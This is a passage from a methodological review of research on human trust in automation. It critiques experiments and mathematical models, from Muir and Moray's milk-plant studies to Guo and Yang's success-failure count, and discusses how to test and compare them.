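When operators distrusted one function of a component, they trusted its other functions less, but their trust in independent components did not change. This counts against any model in which people have a single level of trust in a whole plant.

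### A failed prediction becomes the model

Muir and Moray kept the model despite the reversed order, concluding that models of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines. Lee and See later amended the model by dropping the fixed order.

Other researchers took the 1996 result, which contradicted one model, as evidence for another that reversed its fixed order. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe the 1996 work as showing that trust evolves from faith to dependability to predictability.

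Researchers can reasonably take a hypothesis from a surprising result, but they can't use the same result to test it. The faith-first order fitted the original operators because researchers had derived it from those operators' ratings. To test it, researchers had to recruit new operators and predict beforehand that faith would come first.

### Lee's replications

Lee tested the model's predictions at the University of Tsukuba, with a reprogrammed version of the plant and twelve male students. Three of them crashed the plant by failing to keep up the volume of milk in the main vat, so Lee analysed the other nine. The table shows how much of the variation in those nine students' overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

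| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Experiment, pump without errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, so the results supported neither Muir's order nor the reverse. An online atlas of replications lists the published version of Lee's study as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*.

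Lee then repeated the experiment with twelve engineering undergraduates, half of them women, because the original operators had been engineers. Two more plants crashed. Dependability again did best at most stages, but faith did best at the end of training.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first group | Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Time with the automatic pump | 12% | 64% | 27% |
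| Best predictor of trust over time | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
| Competence or responsibility | Competence | Responsibility | Responsibility |

Long and colleagues also reported two experiments that supported neither order. Lee's analysis of the engineering students draws partly on Long and colleagues' work, so the two reports are not fully independent.

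These replications provide stronger evidence against a fixed order than for dependability. With nine operators, all the estimates are rough. In the first training session, predictability accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in trust, a correlation of 0.91. The true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.98, so dependability's slightly higher figure is little evidence of a stronger link. Lee had calculated that ten operators would be enough to detect a link between faith and trust as strong as the original one. But the prediction was that faith would be more strongly linked to trust than the other two ratings were, and detecting a difference between links usually takes many more people.

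Another problem is that asking operators how far they can count on the pump to do its job is very close to asking how far they trust it. Dependability may have predicted trust best simply because of this similarity.

The same is true of the reversal from competence to responsibility. Barber's fiduciary responsibility is a duty to put other people's interests first, but the questionnaire asked whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system. An operator could easily regard that as competence. In Lee's first group, ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at 0.79.

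Lee suggested that responsibility might matter more to people who leave the pump on automatic, and competence to those who control it by hand. The first group's results gave this some support, but the group had only three operators of each kind. If the suggestion were right, competence should have regained its importance among the engineering students, who controlled the pump by hand nearly three-quarters of the time, but it did not.

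Lee pointed to social change to explain why dependability had replaced faith. Automation was unfamiliar to most people in the 1980s, whereas the students of 2018 had grown up with it. This may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any failure to replicate an old result. Lee's students were also in Japan, answered in Japanese and received no bonus for good performance, and any of these differences could explain the result instead. Lee's explanation would be testable if it came with a prediction about people today, such as that those who have had little contact with automation should still begin with faith.

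### What the regressions could not show

Even a much larger replication would have a weakness, because the regressions compare operators with each other, while Muir's model describes what an individual operator's trust depends on. Suppose that after a week every operator trusts the pump because they find it highly predictable, and they all rate its predictability at about 90. Ratings that barely differ can't predict who trusts the pump more, so predictability will seem unimportant in the regression, even though everyone's trust depends on it.

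An experimenter could separate predictability from performance by changing the pump. A pump that always delivers 10 per cent too much and one whose flow varies erratically by about 10 per cent in either direction both do their job badly, but only the first is easy to predict. If early trust depends on predictability, new operators who can see the true flow should trust the steady pump almost as much as a perfect one, and much more than the erratic one. As they gain experience and dependability becomes more important, they should trust the steady pump less than the perfect one. If operators distrusted both faulty pumps equally from the start, the result would contradict the model.

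The nine plants almost provide this comparison, but in Lee's version the pump with a constant error was much less accurate than the one with random errors. The constant error was 10 per cent, while the random errors had a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so their average size was only about 1.6 per cent. A standard deviation of about 12.5 per cent would have made the average errors equal.

### From the milk plant to the motorway

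Lee also studied the three components in a driving simulator. Fifty-six drivers aged 19 to 75 used a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed, but could hand control back to them at short notice. Half learned beforehand why this might happen. In the third of four drives, the car handed back control on a bend because of either sudden fog or a malfunction.

This time Lee had predicted that dependability would matter most. Drivers' dependability ratings were the best predictor of trust, alone or together with another rating, at nearly every stage. The main exception was among less informed drivers after their practice drive, when faith was the best predictor. The result is stronger evidence than the original finding because Lee made the prediction after the first milk experiment and tested it on new people. But the question about dependability was still almost a question about trust.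 The thesis also prints identical wording for the dependability and faith questions, though this may be a misprint, since drivers' answers to the two differed.

Another of Lee's predictions was much easier to contradict. Lee expected a trouble-free fourth drive to restore trust after the fog but not after the malfunction. On the 100-point scale, average trust rose from 65 to 68 among drivers who had met fog, and from 59 to 68 among those who had experienced a malfunction. Contrary to the prediction, trust had recovered completely after the malfunction. This result was hard to dispute because Lee had specified a condition and a direction, and testing the prediction didn't require comparing overlapping ratings.

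### Clare's unmanned vehicles

In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) modeled people who supervise several unmanned vehicles with the help of an automatic scheduler. The model is a computer simulation, so it can produce numerical predictions, but the ideas behind it are familiar from the conceptual models: operators trust the scheduler less when it performs worse than they expected, and they intervene more when they trust it less.

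*Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) reports Clare's test of two of the model's predictions. In the simulation, performance was especially sensitive to operators' initial trust. Operators with lower initial trust intervened more, which the mission needed, and so performance was better. Before the mission, Clare therefore gave some operators information intended to lower their trust and others information intended to raise it. A control group received neither.

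The three groups performed equally well, but those with lowered trust made significantly more errors than the rest. Clare suggested that their frequent interventions had overloaded them. Among people who often played video games, however, those with lowered trust performed significantly better than those with raised trust. Hussein and colleagues explained that the gamers worked quickly and so had mental capacity to spare.

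The other prediction was that operators with higher expectations would perform better. To raise expectations, Clare showed operators a graph comparing their progress with that of high performers, but their performance didn't improve. Clare thought the graph had probably frustrated them and lowered their expectations instead. If so, the experiment never tested the prediction, because the test depended on the auxiliary assumption that the graph would raise expectations. Clare could have checked this assumption by asking operators what they expected before and after they saw the graph.

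### A refinement or a rescue

Clare's abstract describes the model's quantitative predictions as validated and reports that lowering gamers' trust improved performance by 10 per cent. Hussein and colleagues give a less favourable account, because the prediction failed for the operators as a whole. Whether the result for gamers still supports the prediction depends on how Clare came to single them out as a group.

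A subgroup explanation is a legitimate refinement of the model if the researcher names the subgroup in advance, or if the reason for singling it out leads to new predictions that turn out to be right. If the only reason for choosing the subgroup is that the effect appeared there, the explanation only protects the model from a failed prediction. The effect may be due to chance. Even if lowering trust affected nobody, a researcher who checked six unrelated subgroups at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one significant effect.

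The thesis's table of contents lists hypotheses about initial trust, expectations and delays in information, but none about gamers, who first appear in a heading in the results. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the decision to analyze gamers as a subgroup came after the hypotheses.

The explanation does have some basis, though. Clare's simulation already allowed for overload, with interventions improving performance up to a point and then making it worse. Operators whose trust was lowered also made more errors, which fits the explanation. But a simulation that includes overload should have been able to predict that most operators would have too little capacity to benefit. The experiment showed that, at the least, the simulation's numbers for these operators were wrong.

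The 10 per cent figure comes from comparing gamers with lowered trust to gamers with raised trust, so it can't show whether lowering trust helped or raising it did harm. If gamers did benefit from lowered trust while the average stayed the same, other people must have done worse. Suppose a third of the operators were gamers and lowering their trust improved their performance by 10 per cent. For the overall average to stay exactly the same, everyone else's performance would have to fall by 5 per cent. Researchers should test directly whether the effect differs between gamers and others, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish a difference.

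There are also two explanations of why gamers might benefit. According to Hussein and colleagues, they had spare capacity. According to Clare's abstract, they were more likely to trust automation too much, so they had more to gain from trusting it less. Both could be true, but an experiment could separate them by keeping some gamers and some other operators busy with an extra task. The table shows how operators with lowered trust should then perform, compared with similar operators whose trust the experimenter did not manipulate.

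| Operators with lowered trust | If spare capacity matters | If excessive trust matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gamers, light workload | Better | Better |
| Gamers, heavy workload | No better, or worse | Better |
| Others, light workload | Better | No better |
| Others, heavy workload | Worse | No better |

The results in the second and third rows would distinguish between the explanations. If lowering trust made no difference in any row, the original gamer result was probably due to chance. The experimenter would have to publish the predictions beforehand, recruit enough gamers for a fair comparison, and measure trust after the briefing to check that it had fallen. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes three groups of operators who received different trust priming, so the procedure for such a study already exists.

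### Does trust earn its place?

All these experiments were based on the assumption that trust is worth measuring. But if people simply use reliable machines more than unreliable ones, a researcher could predict their behaviour from the machine's reliability without measuring trust.

Muir and Moray's strong correlation between trust and use doesn't show that trust influences use. A faulty pump gives operators reason to trust it less and to use it less, so the two would fall together even if trust had no influence on use. If reliability had a correlation of 0.6 with trust and 0.45 with use, trust and use would have a correlation of 0.27 even if trust added no information about use beyond what reliability provides.

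To find out whether trust adds anything, a researcher can compare two regressions:

*U* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R*

*U* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*T*

*U* is the share of time an operator leaves the pump on automatic, *R* is the pump's reliability, and *T* is the operator's trust. With the correlations above, both regressions account for 20 per cent of the variation in use. If the correlation between trust and use were 0.5 instead of 0.27, the first regression would still account for 20 per cent, but trust would add eight points to the second, bringing it to 28 per cent.

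A suitable experiment might use four pumps that deliver the right flow on 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of runs. Each operator would work with all four pumps in random order. She would first have to leave each pump on automatic for 20 runs, so that distrustful operators saw as much of its performance as trusting ones. She would then rate her trust before choosing freely between automatic and manual control for the next 20 runs, so that she could not base the rating on those choices.

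The researcher should estimate both regressions from half of the operators and use them to predict what the other half did. She shouldn't compare how well they fit the data used to estimate them, because the second can never fit those data worse than the first (setting *b*₂ to zero makes the two identical). If the second regression makes clearly smaller prediction errors, trust is worth including. If its errors are no smaller, in a study large enough to detect a useful improvement, then trust as she measured it adds nothing useful to reliability as a predictor for this task.

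Even if trust ratings improve the predictions of use, they may do so only because they reflect operators' opinions of how often the pump works, which can differ even when operators see the same pump. The researcher should therefore also ask each operator for the probability that the next run will be right, and include the answer in both regressions. If trust no longer improves the predictions, beliefs about reliability explain why it did before. Both regressions should also include operators' confidence in their own manual control, for the same reason. Among Lee's engineering students, use of the automatic pump averaged 31 per cent when trust was higher than self-confidence and 25 per cent when trust was lower.

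The experiment has to hold risk constant, or at least include it in both regressions. Hussein and colleagues cite two studies in which people relied on automation less when the risk was high, although their trust had not changed. Lee and See's diagram allows for this, but if risk varied unnoticed, trust would look like a poor predictor of reliance.

Existing studies offer some evidence that reliability alone doesn't determine whether people use automation. In Lee's first group, all nine operators worked with the same nine plants, yet three always used the automatic pump and three never did. The pumps' reliability can't explain that difference. Trust might, because the three who always used the automatic pump gave it higher trust ratings. Lee calls the difference in ratings significant, but the reported p-values are above 0.4, and six people are too few to settle the question.

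Stephanie Drzakowski used a much larger sample of 253 students, who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and could use an automatic screener to help. She found that trust increased their use of the screener. If all the students had the same screener, differences in its reliability could not have produced this result, though differences in their beliefs about its reliability could have. She also reports that trust increased monitoring, whereas Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

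Even if trust ratings accurately predicted people's use of a machine, that wouldn't show that trust *causes* them to use it, since a general liking for technology could increase both. To test causation, an experimenter has to change trust without changing the machine's performance. The milk plant's display errors come close to doing this, because a wrong number on the screen doesn't change how much milk the pump delivers.

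In both of Lee's groups, average trust was eight or nine points lower with a randomly wrong display than with an accurate one, but use of the automatic pump hardly differed. In the first group, trust was 83 with the accurate display and 75 with the wrong one, while use was 65 and 63 per cent. Among the engineering students, trust was 84 and 75, and use was 30 and 26 per cent. The difference in the students' use could be due to chance.

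This result counts against the claim that trust guides reliance, but it isn't decisive. Six of the nine operators in the first group never switched between manual and automatic control, so no change in their trust could have shown up in their behaviour. A wrong display also makes manual control harder, which gives operators a reason to stay with the automatic pump even when they trust it less. A better experiment would recruit people who had used both modes during training, and would change their trust by describing the pump's maker instead of showing them a faulty display.

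## Turning the model into equations and comparing it with rivals

Muir's model predicts which of an operator's opinions should matter most at each stage, but not how far her trust should fall when the pump fails once, or how many good runs she would have to see before her trust recovered. An equation has to specify how much one failure lowers trust, whether the tenth failure lowers it as much as the first, and how long the loss lasts, and an experiment can contradict any of these predictions.

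### A memory of one trial

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an equation for trust in a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce the equation, which in slightly simpler notation is:

*T*(*n*) = *φ*₁*T*(*n* − 1) + *A*₁[*P*(*n*) + *φ*₂*P*(*n* − 1)] + *A*₂[*F*(*n*) + *φ*₃*F*(*n* − 1)] + *e*(*n*)

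| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T*(*n*), *T*(*n* − 1) | Trust after this trial and after the previous one |
| *P* | Performance: the plant's output divided by its input |
| *F* | The fault on that trial, if there was one |
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | How much performance and faults count |
| *φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃ | How much of the previous trial's trust, performance and fault carries over |
| *e*(*n*) | Random variation |

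Lee and Moray had started with a regression in which trust depended only on the current trial. That equation implies that trust returns to normal as soon as a fault is over, whereas in the longer one trust also depends on its value on the previous trial. Suppose an operator's trust has settled at 8, *φ*₁ is 0.7, *φ*₃ is zero, and a fault on a single trial lowers trust by two points without affecting output. Her trust drops to 6, then climbs to 6.6, 7.0 and 7.3 over the next three trials, because 70 per cent of the remaining loss carries over each time. Lee and Moray used their data to decide how many earlier trials to include. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that going back two or three trials did not make the equation fit any better.

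In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust fell and then recovered while a fault continued. The equation can't produce this pattern if performance is constant and *φ*₁ is between 0 and 1, because trust would move steadily towards a new level and stay there. The recovery would have to come from a change in performance, perhaps because operators had learned to work around the fault. A researcher can check this against the plant's recorded output.

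The equation is also linear, so the same fault lowers an operator's trust by two points whether her trust was 9 or 4, and the tenth fault lowers it as much as the first. If her trust was 2, the fault would lower it to 0, which isn't on the scale. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray don't explain why trust should be a linear combination.

### The gap between trust and self-confidence

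An operator who trusts a controller may still trust herself more. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, made this part of Lee and See's model into a set of equations. They started from decision field theory, which describes how a preference between two options builds up over time:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₐ(*n*) + *e*ₐ(*n*)

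*C*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*C*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₘ(*n*) + *e*ₘ(*n*)

*G*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *C*(*n*)

*T* is the operator's trust in the automation, and *C* is her confidence in her own manual control. *B*ₐ and *B*ₘ are her current beliefs about what the automation and her manual control can do, *s* is how quickly her trust and confidence follow those beliefs, and the last two terms are random variation. *G* is her preference for the automation.

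Suppose *s* is 0.2, there is no random variation, and all values are on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator whose trust is 0.5 learns that the controller deserves 0.9. Her trust rises to 0.58, then 0.64, then 0.70. If her self-confidence stays at 0.65 and she uses whichever option she prefers, she switches to the controller at the third step. If the equation had no memory of her earlier trust, she would switch at the first step.

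Hussein and colleagues describe how the model then closes Lee and See's loop by feeding the performance of whichever is running the plant, the operator or the automation, back into the operator's trust and self-confidence.

In these equations, an operator's choices depend only on the gap between trust and self-confidence, so an operator with trust of 0.9 and self-confidence of 0.8 should make the same choices as one with 0.4 and 0.3. Self-confidence doesn't appear in the equation for trust, so on this point Gao and Lee agree with Lee and See's diagram rather than Hoff and Bashir's.

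The model reproduces two earlier findings, that trust changes slowly and that reliance isn't a linear function of trust and self-confidence. Gao and Lee acknowledge that it needs to be fitted to a wider range of data. It also assumes that the capabilities of the operator and the automation are known.

There is earlier evidence that trust and self-confidence together predict use. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's 1992 dissertation, presents a time-series equation that accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. But the equation also included a bias for each operator, a general leaning towards automatic or manual control, and such biases can account for much of the variation. In Jieun Lee's first group at the milk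 plant, where most operators never switched modes, one constant per operator would account for most of it with no trust in the equation. The biases in the dissertation weren't arbitrary, since they matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, but a lasting attitude is different from trust that changes with experience.

### Inferring trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek wanted a robot to estimate its supervisor's trust every few seconds without stopping to ask. Their model, OPTIMo, treats trust as a hidden quantity that depends on the robot's performance and affects what the supervisor does. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, gives the expected level of trust after each short window of time as:

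*T*(*n*) = *T*(*n* − 1) + *w*₀ + *w*₁*P*(*n*) + *w*₂[*P*(*n*) − *P*(*n* − 1)]

*P* runs from 0 when the robot is failing to 1 when it is performing well. The weights *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂ differ from person to person. A second equation gives the probability that the supervisor takes over:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *v*₀ + *v*₁*T*(*n*) + *v*₂[*T*(*n*) − *T*(*n* − 1)] + *v*₃*E*(*n*)

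*E* is 1 if she has some other reason to take over, such as a new target, and 0 otherwise. The program works backwards from this equation. If the robot seems to be doing well but the supervisor grabs the controls for no outside reason, high trust becomes less likely and the program lowers its estimate. (Because the estimate comes from behaviour, it needs a check against people's own ratings.)

Xu tested the model on 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, a motorway and a forest path. The researchers rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted ten parameters to each person's first five sessions and used those parameters to predict the ratings in the other five. The typical error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the program updated its estimate every three seconds, and 0.12 when it updated once a session.

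With the weights fitted to one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 in every three-second window in which the robot did well. It fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed, and by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. With these weights, steady performance above 0.58 would raise trust to its maximum, and steady performance below 0.58 would lower it to zero. The model can therefore hardly represent a supervisor who watches a mediocre robot for an hour and ends up trusting it moderately.

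With the same participant's parameters, an intervention is 99.6 per cent likely when trust is steady at 0.80 but only 9 per cent likely at 0.85. Five short sessions provide little data for estimating such a sharp change.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule:

*T* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values represent the attitude the person brings to the task. Suppose a success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*.

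| Starting point | Trust | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 8, *b* = 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| *a* = 18, *b* = 2 (ten successes later) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

When trust is 0.80, a failure lowers it by 0.18. If ten successes first raise trust to 0.90, a failure lowers it by only 0.12, because the person has more evidence. But she then needs 27 successes to get back to 0.90, compared with 12 to get back to 0.80 in the first case.

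In the last row, where someone starts with little trust, a success raises trust by 0.07 and a failure lowers it by 0.05, although failures still carry three times the weight. So the model predicts that failures change trust more than successes do among people who trust a machine, but can change it less among people who don't. The usual verbal claim that "failures count for more" doesn't make this distinction.

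The equation also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, trust approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75, whatever the starting values. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, trust approaches 0.44. Lee and See's graph of trust against capability could not give figures like these.

The model would be contradicted if a success lowered trust or a failure raised it. For example, a driver might trust a navigation system less after it finds the quickest way to a doctor's appointment she had never told it about. It would also be contradicted if the order of events affected the final level of trust, since that level depends only on the number of successes and failures. In the model, three failures and ten successes take a person from 0.80 to 0.62 whether the failures come first or last.

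However, one lower rating after a success would not contradict the model. Guo and Yang treat each rating as a random draw from a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* at 8 and *b* at 2, ratings would typically differ from the average by about 0.12, far more than the 0.02 that a success adds to the average, so the rating would fall after a success 46 per cent of the time. To contradict the model, a researcher would have to show that ratings fall on average over many successes.

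Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who flew four simulated drones while a detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable looked for threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model started with an estimate based on the other 38 people's ratings, then adjusted it using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error in predicting the ratings was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

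### What the equations leave undefined

Writing a model as an equation doesn't define its variables. Muir's sum has a symbol for faith, but an experimenter still has to decide how to measure faith. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues make the same complaint about a model by Itoh and Tanaka, in which trust takes different values under different operating conditions. Some of the values depend on the operator's personality, but Itoh and Tanaka suggest no way of measuring personality or faith. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also find that existing models in general don't explain well enough how measurements of trust relate to the models or their parts.

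An equation does make it easier to see when a model has a strange consequence. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose an example of their own, in which trust built up over hours or days is a product:

Trust = relative risk × reliance × *p*

Relative risk is the automation's failure rate divided by the operator's own, averaged over time. Reliance is the share of time she uses the automation, and *p* is the share of all lost points that were lost while the automation was on. Suppose she uses the automation for half of her tasks and fails at 20 per cent of the tasks she does herself. If the automation fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, her trust is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.08. If it fails at 40 per cent, her trust is 2 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.67, which is eight times as high even though the automation is worse.

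Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues state this consequence themselves but don't defend it. It can make sense, since someone who keeps using a machine that often fails must trust it a good deal. But the equation is then circular, because reliance is part of the definition of trust.

Equations that work for one task may also need new terms for another. Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation to fighter pilots who use automated decision aids. They added danger, which wasn't relevant in Lee and Moray's juice plant. They let faults take any size from 0 to 100 per cent instead of one of four sizes, and they replaced the memory of one trial with a weighted average over several, using different weights for different types of pilot. They based the longer memory on the literature and hoped to improve it with data from pilots in a cockpit simulator. An experiment with pilots would therefore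 test a new model, and a good result wouldn't show that the original equation applies to flying.

Guo and Yang list similar limits for their count. The machine's ability has to stay constant, each outcome has to be a success or a failure, and the person has to learn the outcome immediately. A manager who uses an AI model to translate contracts may get a translation that is mostly right and discover a mistake months later. The equation doesn't specify what to add to *a* or *b* in that case, or when.

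### Parameters that absorb the misfit

An equation with enough adjustable parameters can fit random quirks in the data, which won't recur. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the usual sign is that a model does much worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. Before OPTIMo, Xu fitted an equation for how single events change trust. Its typical error was 0.13 on the 96 cases used to fit it and 0.19 on 24 others.

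Fitting a separate equation to each person makes overfitting more likely, because each person supplies so little data. Xu also fitted Lee and Moray's equation to the drone supervisors. When each person had separate coefficients, fitted to five ratings, the typical error on later sessions was between 0.27 and 0.32. Using one set of coefficients for everyone reduced it to 0.14. People differ in how they trust, but five ratings per person were too few to estimate those differences.

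Personal parameters can also hide a failure of the model. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted Guo and Yang's equation to 130 new people, who used a threat detector that was only 62 to 70 per cent reliable. The typical error was 0.078 overall, but 0.243 for 14 people whose ratings swung widely. For this group, the average starting values were 3.83 for *a* and 3.47 for *b*, and each success or failure added less than 0.1. With those values, predicted trust hardly moves from 0.52 over 100 trials. The equation treats the swings as random variation, so people who might have contradicted the model are instead described as having unusual parameters.

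Chung and Yang call these people "oscillators", as Guo and Yang had done with similar participants. They call 91 others "Bayesian decision makers", because their trust changed roughly as the equation predicts, and 25 with very low trust "disbelievers". But they sorted people into these groups partly by how well the equation fitted them, so it is close to circular to say that the equation fails for someone because she is an oscillator. The label would explain something if researchers could use it to predict how she behaved in a different task, or could predict it from something they had measured beforehand.

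Chung and Yang tried the latter, using seven characteristics, including extraversion and neuroticism, to predict each person's group. Their predictions were right 70 per cent of the time for people they had set aside for testing. But 91 of the 130 people were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that group would also be right about 70 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is therefore no evidence in favour of their method, although it correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators, which the simpler rule could not.

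### Which rival to beat

Guo and Yang found that their model was significantly more accurate than both Lee and Moray's and OPTIMo. Xu had already compared OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's equation. The table shows the typical errors (root mean square errors, on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Model | Guo and Yang's comparison | Xu's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 0.072 | Not included |
| Lee and Moray, fitted to each person | 0.101 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
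| Lee and Moray, fitted to everyone together | Not included | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

The two comparisons rank OPTIMo and the personal version of Lee and Moray's equation in opposite orders. Guo and Yang altered both rivals so that all three models used only the machine's record of successes and failures. This gave the models the same information but removed the supervisor's interventions, from which OPTIMo infers trust. Their result shows that counting successes and failures makes better use of that record than the altered rivals do, but it leaves open whether their model would beat OPTIMo where a supervisor can take over and the program can detect when she does.

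Guo and Yang suggest that their equation did better because it lets trust settle as evidence accumulates, while both rivals change trust by the same amount however long a person has used the machine. Its predictions also stay between 0 and 1, while the rivals' predictions can fall outside that range.

A simpler rival than either of these is to predict that a person's trust will stay where it was when she last reported it. This rule has no parameters and requires no theory of trust, but it might do well, because many people's ratings hardly change. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the trust of a Bayesian decision maker with that group's average parameters would go from 0.64 to 0.66 over 100 trials with a detector that was right 66 per cent of the time. Guo and Yang's results also suggest that much of their model's accuracy comes from recent ratings. Its typical error was 0.059 when it received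 a rating every second trial and 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. Unless the model predicts trust better than the last rating does, its accuracy is weak evidence that people count successes and failures.

Xu included a very simple rival, a running total of the button presses supervisors made during the sessions to report that they had gained or lost trust. This total needs no fitting. Xu checked how many people's later ratings rose and fell with each model's predictions closely enough to be statistically significant. This was true of eight of the 21 people for the running total, seven for OPTIMo, and two for the personal versions of Lee and Moray's equation, which is about what chance would produce at the threshold Xu used. OPTIMo, which has ten parameters per person, did no better than the running total on this measure, though it has other advantages, such as giving an estimate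 on the same scale as the ratings.

Hussein and colleagues found that modellers usually validate a model of trust by showing that it can reproduce data from an experiment, which is an easier test than predicting new data. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule in their review, *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*. From 1,916 search results for the years 2013 to 2023, they kept 101 papers that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. They excluded models based only on a regression on ratings from an earlier study, unless a second study had tested the result.

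All 101 papers report some experimental validation because Vinanzi and colleagues included only papers that did. Many of the other search results were duplicates or concerned different subjects, so the figure doesn't mean that 5 per cent of models have passed a test. Some of the models describe how far a robot should trust a person. And even if a robot works well when it uses a model of trust, the experiment may not show that the model is better than a simpler one.

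Comparisons are most informative when the rival models predict different results. Suppose two groups see an aid make the same number of errors, but one group sees most of them early and the other sees most of them late. In Guo and Yang's model, the groups should end with equal trust. In Lee and Moray's, the late-error group should trust the aid less, because the effect of the other group's early errors has faded. If first impressions matter most, as some evidence on early errors suggests, the late-error group should trust the aid more.

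Holland and Neyedli's experiment with orange and blue pixels came close to this design, since the assistant's average reliability was 75 per cent for both groups. The group that saw most of the errors late reported more trust throughout, which fits neither equation. Guo and Yang could fairly reply that they had limited their model to machines whose ability doesn't change. That reply wouldn't work if an experimenter kept the aid's reliability at a constant 75 per cent and some people, by chance, saw more of its errors early on.
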